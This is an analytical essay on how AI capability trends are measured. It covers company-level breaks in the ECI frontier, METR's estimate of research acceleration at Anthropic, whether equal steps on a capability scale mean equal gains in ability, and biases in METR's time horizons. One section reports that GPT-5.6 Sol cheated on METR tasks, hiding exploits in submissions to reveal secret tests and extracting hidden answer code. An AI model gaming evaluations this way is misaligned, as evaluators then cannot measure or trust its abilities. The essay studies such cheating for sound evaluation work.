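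A capability frontier can bend even when no company's research has sped up, because it shows only the best model. If one company's models double their time horizon every seven months and another's every four, the frontier steepens when the second company overtakes the first. A breakpoint test would correctly detect that bend, even though both companies had kept their earlier pace.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the ECI frontier by company. The frontier's slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, but the speed-up was in OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's had no visible break then. The slope for Anthropic's models roughly doubled in late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up and took over the frontier. On this account, each speed-up happened at one company rather than across the industry.

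If both companies gained from the same change, large-scale training of reasoning models, then Anthropic's break is the same as OpenAI's, only later, and is little evidence about whether a third break will follow. As nostalgebraist acknowledges, the comparison rests on sparse, noisy data for each company.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

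That range is METR's overall judgement. The statistical estimate behind it is that AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with public ones. Anthropic's own test for acceleration also fits a two-piece line and takes the ratio of its slopes.

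The interval lies well above 1, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. If someone picked October 2025 because the scores seemed to bend there, the interval is also too optimistic, as it is for any break found by searching the data.

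The ratio also depends on the old slope. If Anthropic's models scored unusually low before October 2025, that slope is too shallow, and even steady progress afterwards looks like a speed-up. Raising the old slope by a quarter would reduce the ratio from 1.9 to 1.5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found a ratio of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier growth was understated or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

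### What the unreleased models add

Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and reports that their training runs ended between July and October 2026.

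The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small, but these models matter because they help distinguish a jump from a steeper slope. The newsletter thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate.

AECI scores now rise by about 29 points a year on METR's trend line, which implies about 15 points a year before the break. A one-time jump of 14 points followed by growth at the old rate would produce the same total after one year. By the end of the second year, the faster trend would be 14 points ahead. The newest internal models all fall within the first year, but according to Brinsa they made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

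The data could also reflect both a jump and a faster slope. Using redrawn versions of METR's chart, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matches the data well. The ratio is 1.69 if the faster slope starts ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to make use of the new model. dprkay also considers it possible that the whole pattern might be noise that happens to match expectations.

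| Analysis of Anthropic's models | New slope divided by old slope |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 |

All of these are above 1, so some acceleration is likely. Most are below 2, so METR's "around twice" is a reasonable reading of the benchmark only when combined with METR's other evidence.

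Brinsa writes that METR had the date on which each internal model became available to most Anthropic employees. Combining those dates with public release dates for older models would place the newest points too early relative to the rest and make the bend look sharper than it is.

### What outsiders cannot check

The redactions affect the explanation of the speed-up more than they affect the bend in the chart. METR published the AECI trend, and nostalgebraist also sees Anthropic's late-2025 break in the public ECI. But outsiders cannot rerun the tests on the unreleased models, and most of Anthropic's benchmarks are internal.

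METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster.

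Without that evidence, outsiders can do little to test METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Nostalgebraist's explanation of how the break began could therefore still be right, and the claim about AI's contribution depends mostly on what happened during 2026, the period for which the public has the fewest models to examine.

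If Anthropic releases the internal models, independent tests would show whether their AECI scores hold up on benchmarks the company did not choose. The tests would not quickly settle the size of the acceleration, because the trend before the break was about 15 points a year, and slopes 1.63 and 1.9 times as steep would differ by only about four points after a year.

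## Whether equal steps on the scale mean equal gains in ability

METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 depends on a point on Anthropic's index representing the same gain in ability at every level. If points are easier to gain near the top, scores can rise faster without ability rising any faster. Time horizons have the same problem. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 takes up the same height on METR's chart as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but it may require a much smaller gain in ability.

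### What each kind of scale allows

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by how far we can change their numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, gives only an order. A mineral rated 8 is harder than one rated 4, but we can't tell from the numbers how much harder, and any other numbers in the same order would work equally well.

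An interval scale has equal steps. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30, and the two rises are still equal in Fahrenheit, because the conversion multiplies every reading by one constant and adds another. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as length or duration, has a true zero. Changing its unit only multiplies every value by a constant, so if one duration is twice as long as another in hours, it is also twice as long in minutes.

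Different claims about AI progress need different kinds of scale. An ordinal scale is enough to say that the newest model is the best. We need a scale with equal steps to say that progress has sped up, and a ratio scale to say that ability doubles every seven months. Stevens allowed taking logarithms only of measurements on a ratio scale.

The table shows what happens without a fixed unit. It lists seven imaginary models released at equal intervals, each with twice the time horizon of the one before. The last column uses METR's logistic success curve with a β of 1.

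| Model | Horizon in minutes | Base-2 logarithm of the horizon | Success rate on 8-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 67% |
| 6 | 32 | 5 | 80% |
| 7 | 64 | 6 | 89% |

Growth is exponential in the second column, linear in the third and S-shaped in the fourth, although all three columns describe the same models and put them in the same order. Whether growth is exponential therefore depends on the unit of measurement. The unit can also change the pace of exponential growth. If we squared the horizons, they would still grow exponentially, but with half the doubling time.

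Task length in minutes is on a ratio scale, so METR's doubling times are meaningful as statements about task length. Interpreting them as statements about ability requires a further argument.

### Lewis's case against every y-axis

Gregory Lewis (2026) thinks no argument succeeds in showing that equal steps on the scale mean equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes two conversions behind every capability chart: one from the test result to the trait the test measures, and another from that trait to the ability we care about. Both conversions usually preserve the order of the models, but equal steps are preserved only if both are almost perfectly linear.

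Ordinary benchmark scores are the clearest case where equal steps don't mean equal gains in ability. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. How much ability a step represents depends on which questions the test's designers included. Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points could be a large advance in mathematics, or it could come from one new skill that is enough to solve 60 similar problems.

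Elo ratings, which chess players use, are better founded. The chance that player A beats player B in a game without draws is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A gain of 120 points doubles a player's odds of winning against any opponent, so equal steps on the scale have equal effects on those odds. However, the scale measures winning, and equal gains in rating may not reflect equal gains in ability. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. A recruiter who can reliably spot differences of 1% will choose Alice almost every time, which gives her a far higher rating. A recruiter who can reliably spot only differences of 50% or more will choose between them almost at random. The gap in their ratings therefore depends on the recruiter, even though the gap in their productivity is the same.

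The ECI's steps depend on the assumption that success on every benchmark follows the same S-curve, shifted and stretched to fit. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit of ability, and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. Other curves would give different intervals, and the data provide little basis for choosing between them. Epoch AI tried a straight line, cut off at the top and bottom, and it fitted about as well.

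Lewis accepts that swapping one curve for another would leave the broad picture much the same. But an ECI chart would also keep its general look if we replaced the scores with the models' ranks, which discards the sizes of the gaps between scores. The scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97. Equal steps in rank don't mean equal gains in ability, since a company could climb 100 places by releasing one improvement in 100 instalments.

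For time horizons, Lewis starts from the share of METR's tasks that each model solves. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of about six percentage points in that share. The share rises roughly linearly over time while the horizon rises exponentially, although both are calculated from the same successes and failures.

He then asks what would follow if ability were proportional to the horizon. By his figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. The step between these two versions of one product would then be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. These scores are noisy, but the main problem is that in any exponential series, one doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

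Lewis suspects that the exponential trend has more to do with people than with AI. Psychologists find that the times people take to answer test questions are roughly lognormal, and commonly model them as growing exponentially with the gap between the question's difficulty and the person's skill. If so, an AI model that gains ability at a steady rate will have an exponentially growing time horizon, and the logarithm of the horizon is a better measure of ability than the horizon itself.

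This is a good reason not to describe METR's result as exponential growth in intelligence. It weakens METR's trend line much less, because METR fits the line to the logarithms. Steady progress also remains important, since a steady gain in ability could multiply the length of the work that a model can finish.

### One artefact in two charts

Both the ECI and METR's time horizons appear to speed up in 2024. Lewis's most important point about this evidence for acceleration is that a flaw shared by the two series could explain both changes, even if AI progress never changed pace.

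The explanation depends on discrimination, which is how sharply the success rate on a test responds to a change in ability. From 2024 on, researchers published many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, just as companies began releasing models trained to reason. Lewis found that these newer benchmarks have about 1.5 times the average discrimination of older ones in Epoch AI's fit. Without the penalty Epoch AI uses to restrain its estimates, the ratio is about two. If the index doesn't fully correct for this, the same gain in ability adds more points on the newer benchmarks.

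METR's suite also combines two kinds of task. Its shortest tasks are single actions that take a person a few seconds, and most of the others need a series of steps. If a model's success rate on one step rises from 90% to 95%, its odds of completing that step rise by a factor of 2.1. On a task with ten such steps, its success rate rises from 35% to 60%, and its odds rise by a factor of 2.8. Steady improvement would therefore appear to accelerate as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

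If the whole difference in discrimination carried over into the ECI, steady progress would look 1.5 to 2 times as fast after the change. The slope of the ECI frontier actually roughly doubled, so the proposed artefact could account for much of the apparent acceleration. It could also explain why Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a single benchmark with low discrimination. The faster pace has lasted, but that doesn't count against the artefact, because the distortion would last for as long as the newer tests set the scale.

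Lewis calls his own evidence far from conclusive, and rightly so. The ECI estimates a separate discrimination for each benchmark, so it may already have removed the effect. The dates also fit METR's data poorly. The single-step tasks take people 30 seconds at most, and GPT-4 already had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, well before the apparent break. (Success rates fall so gradually with task length that the short tasks still had some influence on GPT-4's score.)

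It would be useful to recalculate the ECI with only the benchmarks published before 2024, which Lewis did not do. If the bend remained, newer benchmarks could not be its cause. We would learn little if the bend disappeared, because removing so much data could hide a real change. Until someone runs this test, the agreement between the ECI and METR's chart is weaker evidence of acceleration than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

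### From human time to difficulty for AI

METR's success curve assumes that every doubling of human task time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* finds this a bit circular, because METR takes the logarithm of task length as the natural scale of competence and then finds that competence grows steadily on that scale.

The assumption can be tested, because the results show how often each AI succeeds at each length. That is what Nguyen and Fithian did in October 2026 with the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and the results of 26 AIs. Their starting point was the version of METR's curve with a common slope:

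log-odds of success = α − β × log₂ t

Here *t* is the human task time, α is the AI's ability and β is the same for all AIs. They replaced the logarithm of the time with a flexible function of it:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The function *f* converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. It is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces that can flatten out but never fall. METR's Alexander Barry had already tried a separate spline for each AI, but this predicted no better than the common slope. Nguyen and Fithian use one *f* for all 26 AIs, so every AI's results help determine its shape. In their fuller model, each task can also be harder or easier than *f* predicts from its length.

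The fitted *f* is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for AI.

An AI's 50% horizon is the task length at which *f* equals α/β. The steeper *f* is, the more extra ability the AI needs to lengthen its horizon. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

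To put rough numbers on this, suppose that the odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 per doubling on the straight parts of the curve, which is typical of METR's tasks, and that the flat stretch is one fifth as steep. (The one fifth is an assumption for illustration.)

| Rise in horizon | Success rate on the longer tasks before the rise | Improvement in odds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes to 30 minutes | 40% | 1.5-fold |
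| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 12% | 7-fold |

An AI with a three-minute horizon would already complete 40% of half-hour tasks, so it would need only a small improvement to reach 50%. The second rise would need five times as much ability on the model's scale.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the flat stretch helps predict results not used to fit the model. In the same cross-validation that had favoured the common slope, both the simple spline model and the fuller one scored better than the common-slope curve on all 12 measures of accuracy.

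Most of the improvement came from the six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% ranges. For most individual AIs, the improvement is too small to separate from noise, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling them. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the flat stretch is no reason to revise the horizons of recent frontier models.

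Frontier horizons passed through the flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, between GPT-4 and o1. The data can't show whether half-hour tasks are generally about as easy for AI as two-minute ones, or whether METR happened to write hard short tasks and easy medium ones. A different suite could have its flat stretch somewhere else, or have none.

### The same trend in units of ability

It would be natural to conclude that the flat stretch exaggerated METR's growth in 2023 and 2024, but another result in the same paper points the other way. Nguyen and Fithian took the ability α that their fuller model gives each frontier AI and rescaled it into minutes with the formula

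rescaled ability = 2^(u + v α)

choosing the constants *u* and *v* to match METR's published horizons as closely as possible. The rescaled abilities almost coincide with METR's points (*R*² = 0.996), and they match them visibly better than the new model's own time horizons do.

The likely reason is that an AI's estimated ability depends on its results on all the tasks, which range in length from a few seconds to 30 hours. The flat stretch covers only a small part of that range, so METR's straight line is accurate enough to measure ability overall. It is less accurate for converting that ability into minutes for AIs in the middle of the range.

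Equal steps on METR's log chart are therefore close to equal steps in ability, as the new model defines it. Between 2 and 30 minutes, the labels on the axis are unreliable. The warning about the easy rise from 3 minutes to 30 applies much less to the heights of METR's published points than to horizons calculated with the spline. The flat stretch is also unlikely to have caused the apparent acceleration of 2024, because the ability estimates account for that stretch and still follow METR's points.

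Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential growth in METR's data. Their result supports METR's trend as a description of how models improved on this suite. It doesn't show that ability grows exponentially, because the formula above turns a steady rise in α into an exponential, just as we can turn the third column of the first table back into the second. The model also gives all tasks the same discrimination, an assumption Lewis doubts, so the close match can't resolve his doubt.

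### Whether human time is meaningful in itself

METR can reply that the time horizon need not measure ability in the abstract, because people care about hours of work for their own sake. METR proposed the measure as an "intuitive measure of real-world capability compared to humans". An AI that completes a half-hour task saves someone half an hour, even if the task is no harder for the AI than a three-minute one. Vaintrob, who distrusts most benchmark scores, also counts time horizons among the measures with natural units.

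The reply is right about task length, because a doubling of task length is meaningful even when difficulty is uneven. But it is a mistake to treat the hours as a measure of economic value. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa warned that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure may take a person longer to fix.

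Lewis compares METR's horizons with its studies of working programmers. Horizons rose from about one hour to about five during 2025 and 2026. Over roughly the same period, the measured effect of AI on programmers' speed went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speedup of about 20%, with many caveats. So productivity rose by about half while the horizon rose fivefold. Kwa mentions SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. He says he still doesn't know why.

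Human time is even harder to defend as a common unit for all kinds of work. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether hours can measure tasks on one scale when they are difficult for unrelated reasons. Its examples include digging a canal across Mexico by hand, persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine, and discovering the laws of electromagnetism. The objection is weak within software engineering, where human time predicts success well, but it is a strong reason not to infer an AI's prospects in diplomacy from its horizon in programming.

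Uneven difficulty also affects forecasts of the horizon in hours. When ability grows at a steady rate, the horizon's doubling time is proportional to the steepness of *f*. Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimate. If each further doubling of task length added twice as much difficulty as before, the doubling time would lengthen to 7.2 months, even with no slowdown in AI research. If it added half as much, the doubling time would fall to 1.8 months.

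Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why *f* should remain straight for tasks longer than the 30 hours their data cover. Their paper includes a sketch of how the curve might flatten or steepen beyond one day. This now matters in practice because the suite METR introduced in November contains much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

### Two plots to ask for

Construct validity is whether a quantity measures what we want it to measure. For time horizons, it depends largely on whether the tasks resemble real work, whether one number for ability and one for difficulty are enough, and whether human times are accurate and mean the same thing for every task. Nguyen and Fithian assume that all of these conditions hold, so their paper doesn't address Witkin's criticisms, which are mostly about the realism of the tasks and the quality of the times.

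A long time horizon on tasks that a computer can score may reveal little about work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November results showed that models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

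The paper's two diagnostic plots test two narrower requirements. The first, predictiveness, is that human time has to predict difficulty for AI. The second, comparability, is that multiplying human time by a given factor has to increase difficulty by the same amount everywhere on the scale.

The time-to-difficulty plot shows each task's estimated difficulty for AI against its human time. It also shows the fitted curve *f*, with a band for how widely difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian add a reference line that rises by 0.71 standard deviations of difficulty for each standard deviation of log time, the slope at which human time would explain half of the variation in difficulty. The plot allows two checks. If *f* is much flatter than the line, human time predicts difficulty poorly, and if the slope of *f* changes, equal multiples of time do not correspond to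 equal steps in difficulty. On METR's suite, *f* does well overall but fails both checks between 2 and 30 minutes.

The conditional success plot shows the predicted success rate of AIs by release date, with one line for each of seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Equal steps up the vertical axis multiply the odds of success by equal factors. Wide gaps between the lines mean that task length matters, and uneven gaps mean that it matters more in some parts of the range than in others. In the spline model, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes run close together, so an AI whose horizon rises from 4 minutes to 15 has barely improved at any task length.

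How to interpret the plot depends on which statistical model produced it. If METR drew it from the common-slope curve, the gap between the 4-minute and 15-minute lines would always be a factor of about three in the odds, whatever the data looked like, because that model allows no other gap. Similarly, a straight line fitted to the points in the time-to-difficulty plot cannot show a flat stretch. A developer of a new time-horizon benchmark could produce both plots from results it already has by fitting a spline to the successes and failures of all the AIs together.

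## Biases that grow from one generation of models to the next

Even on a scale with equal steps, a fitted line gives the wrong doubling time if something inflates the scores of newer models more than those of older ones. This changes the slope of the line, whereas a constant bias only shifts the line up or down. Testing more models doesn't remove either bias.

### How much a growing bias changes the doubling time

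From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the measured horizon rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes in 32.4 months. That is 6.5 doublings, or one every 5.0 months from end to end. If a bias had inflated only the newest score, by a factor of *k*, the true doubling time in months would be

32.4 / (6.5 − log₂ k)

| Inflation of the newest score | True rise in doublings | True doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 5.0 months |
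| 2-fold | 5.5 | 5.9 months |
| 4-fold | 4.5 | 7.2 months |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 10.1 months |
| 91-fold | 0 | No growth |

Inflation would have to be 91-fold to account for all of the measured growth, but fourfold inflation would be enough for the true doubling time to be seven months, as METR originally estimated.

A line through all six models is less sensitive to one bad score. If only Opus 4.5's horizon were inflated fourfold, correcting it would raise the fitted doubling time from 4.5 months to 5.2. If the inflation instead grew steadily from none for GPT-4 to fourfold for Opus 4.5, correcting it would raise the doubling time to 6.2 months. Steady inflation is also harder to notice because it tilts the line but leaves every residual unchanged, so no statistic calculated from the scores can reveal it. Finding it requires comparing the scores with results from tasks or conditions that the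 bias doesn't affect.

Three separate biases that each inflate scores by an additional 20% a year compound to 73% a year. With that much bias, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would mean a true one of 4.7 months. A growing bias would have to inflate scores by a further factor of three every year to explain the whole difference between METR's old doubling time of seven months and the recent 3.6.

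### Training on tasks that resemble the test

AI companies have commercial reasons to train their models on the kinds of tasks in METR's suite. Shashwat Goel, who wrote *How to game the METR plot*, points out that frontier models had horizons of one to four hours in 2025, a range in which METR's first suite had only 14 tasks. A published appendix lists the topics of the HCAST tasks, and most of those between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A company could buy training data on these topics. Goel doesn't accuse anyone of doing so to look good on METR's chart, and thinks companies probably have other incentives to work on these skills, but the effect on the chart would be the same whatever the motive.

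The reverse may have happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours but none of the six that take two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. Goel suspects that Anthropic had avoided training it to hack. If so, a later decision to train for cybersecurity would have lengthened the horizons of Anthropic's models without much progress elsewhere.

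A few tasks can change a model's measured time horizon substantially. A commenter on Goel's post gives overall success rates of 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. On a suite of 170 tasks, that is a difference of eight or nine tasks, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long as GPT-5's. At that rate, targeted training would inflate a model's horizon fourfold if it let the model solve roughly 17 tasks it would otherwise have failed.

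Such training makes a model better at those tasks, so its horizon on METR's suite is still correct. But assuming that the model has improved as fast at other software work would overestimate its ability there. This overestimate probably grows over time, because GPT-4 came out before companies began large-scale training by trial and error on problems that a computer can grade. In his January note for METR, Thomas Kwa concedes that any task a computer can grade can also be used for training. To avoid overestimating real-world performance at all, METR would have to build more realistic exercises than the companies do, which he calls hard.

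Several people replied to Goel, including METR staff. One staff member replaced the logistic curve with a crude straight-line fit and still found exponential growth, and Goel came to accept that the choice of curve hardly matters. He still considered the overlap between METR's topics and the companies' priorities the more serious problem. Another commenter replied that the trend does not depend on the 14 tasks, because it is based on six years of data and on replications with other tasks.

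That reply is stronger for the long-run trend than for the recent pace, because targeted training intensified in the same years that the trend steepened. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which is a useful comparison because recent training has not emphasized its conditions. WeirdML is only one benchmark with a short history, so this evidence is weak. If the result is typical of tasks outside the companies' priorities, targeted training may explain part of the acceleration but not the growth that preceded it.

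Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* reports that people with access to Gemini 4 before its launch said it did well on benchmarks but less well when employees used it for work. Google disputed this, and another employee denied that the model struggles with messy coding tasks. Even if the critics are right, the article doesn't make the same comparison for earlier Gemini models, so it doesn't show that the gap between benchmark results and performance at work is growing.

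A direct test would use new tasks that take humans a known amount of time, on topics that companies have little reason to train for. METR would give these tasks to old and new models and compare the resulting time horizons with those from the existing suite. If the bias were growing, the gap between the two horizons would widen with each generation.

### What private tasks can rule out

A model might also have seen the test tasks during training. In METR's current suite, TH1.1, the statements and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks are public: one of the 66 very short tasks, 28 of the 157 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. The public listings include a request that developers not train on them. If developers did so anyway, or if the solutions entered their training data by accident, newer models' scores should drop more than older models' when METR leaves out the public tasks.

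When Alexander Barry of METR left out the public tasks, only Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon changed much. It fell by 40%, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimization problems. Barry therefore suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can move one score.

His explanation is plausible. Even without Anthropic's denial, the evidence that answers leaked would be weak, because leaks should affect many recent models and this drop affects only one. The 80% horizons are less reassuring, because most recent models do somewhat worse at that threshold when the public tasks are excluded. Private tasks also protect only against leaked answers, since a company can keep every METR task out of its training data and still train on thousands of similar problems.

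### How to count runs in which the model cheats

In June 2026, METR could not get a usable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness, a program in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

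METR's standard rule counts a cheating run as a failure. METR also calculated the horizon under two other rules. The last column of the table adds the doubling time from Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 5.3 hours about seven months earlier.

| Cheating runs count as | Sol's 50% horizon (95% range) | Doubling time since Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours (5–40) | 6.5 months |
| Missing data | 71 hours (13–11,400) | 1.9 months |
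| Successes | More than 270 hours | Less than 1.3 months |

The choice of rule changes the horizon by a factor of more than 24, or 4.6 doublings. The lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

None of the three rules measures what Sol could have done without cheating. Counting the runs where it cheated as failures underestimates it if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with solutions it never produced. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that best reveal a strong model's limits.

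The effect of cheating seems to be growing. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's strict rule and 13 hours under the lenient one, though it is an AI-generated news report and therefore a weak source. The lenient horizon is 2.3 times the strict one, compared with at least 24 times for Sol. The strict rule stops detected cheating from inflating the trend, and may even make recent growth look too slow.

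Undetected cheating is more dangerous, because METR counts it as success. Suppose that a fraction *c* of the runs that would honestly fail turn into undetected cheats. The measured success rate reaches 50% where the honest rate is

q = (0.5 − c) / (1 − c)

If *c* is a tenth, the honest rate at the measured horizon is 44%, and on a curve with a β of 0.86, the measured horizon is about 30% too long. If *c* is a quarter, the measured horizon is more than twice as long as it should be. If *c* is one half, the measured success rate never falls below 50%, however long the task, so there is no finite horizon. This is also why the estimate for Sol becomes so large when METR counts detected cheats as successes.

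METR considered none of its three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other models, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on the trend is sensible for a safety assessment, but nobody can then use Sol as further evidence for it.

For each model on a chart, a tester should publish the share of runs with detected cheating and the horizon under both the strict and the lenient rule. Cheating doesn't matter for a model if its two horizons are close. If they are far apart, the tester can close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. Rewording the instructions may also help, since METR believes that prompts and task wording influence how often models cheat.

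### Test software and spending per task

Changing the test software biases the trend if the new software helps newer models more than older ones. METR's switch from Vivaria to Inspect allows a rough check, because METR ran five models on both, from GPT-4o (May 2024) to Opus 4.5 (November 2025). A line fitted to their score changes rises by about half a doubling per year in favour of the newer models, but its 95% range runs from −0.3 to 1.3 doublings per year, so the slope could easily be chance. Rerunning old models on the new software is the right precaution, though it isn't always possible. METR did not re-estimate GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because doing so would have required significant changes to the program that lets models use tools.

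Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent advance comes from code interpreters, verification tools and harnesses, and less from the underlying models. Counting those tools makes sense when measuring what AI products can do, but it biases a forecast of the benefits of larger models. METR runs public models in its own harness, so improvements to the harnesses that companies sell can't explain much of the growth on its chart.

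Part of the rise in horizons may also come from larger budgets, if newer models run longer and use more computing power on each task. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenfold increase in budget doubles the horizon, and that spending per task rose tenfold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. One of the 6.5 doublings would then come from spending, and the doubling time at a constant budget would be 5.9 months instead of 5.0.

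One way to control for this is to include cost in the measure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more. The cost includes running the agent, computing time for experiments and human labour.

METR measured the expenditure horizon of six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave the models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record that was already highly optimized. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains were noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. Across the six models,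 the expenditure horizon ranged from $0 to $3,300.

The newer models did better with the same maximum budget, so rising spending does not explain all the progress. But the results can't confirm METR's doubling time, because they cover one task and growth that starts from $0 has no doubling time. For its main chart, METR could test old and new models at the same cost per task and fit a second line through those scores.

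### Tasks that a computer can grade

METR needs tasks that a computer can score, and these differ from much of the work that people do. Witkin quotes some differences that METR itself lists. Automatic scoring leaves little room for open-ended solutions or value judgements. The tasks involve no other agents to work with or compete against, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize a single mistake.

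A constant penalty for messier work would not change the slope of the trend. In METR's 2025 comparison, success rates were lower on messier tasks but rose about as much as on less messy ones. The same gain in percentage points can even mean faster growth when it starts from a lower level. A rise from 5% to 45% multiplies the odds of success by about 16, whereas a rise from 40% to 80% multiplies them by six.

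AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that is much harder to grade than anything in METR's suite. The researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars for model use and computing, and six days. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both submissions. Among other faults, the agents dropped promising ideas after testing them on poor or synthetic data, and they answered criticism by adding caveats.

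Those rejections show a large gap between AI performance on gradable tasks and on open-ended research. Two papers from one generation of models can't show whether the gap is widening. Repeating the exercise with each new generation could, if the reviewers' scores are fine enough to register partial progress. Reviewers should also not know which papers come from an AI, since those who know may prefer their own approach.

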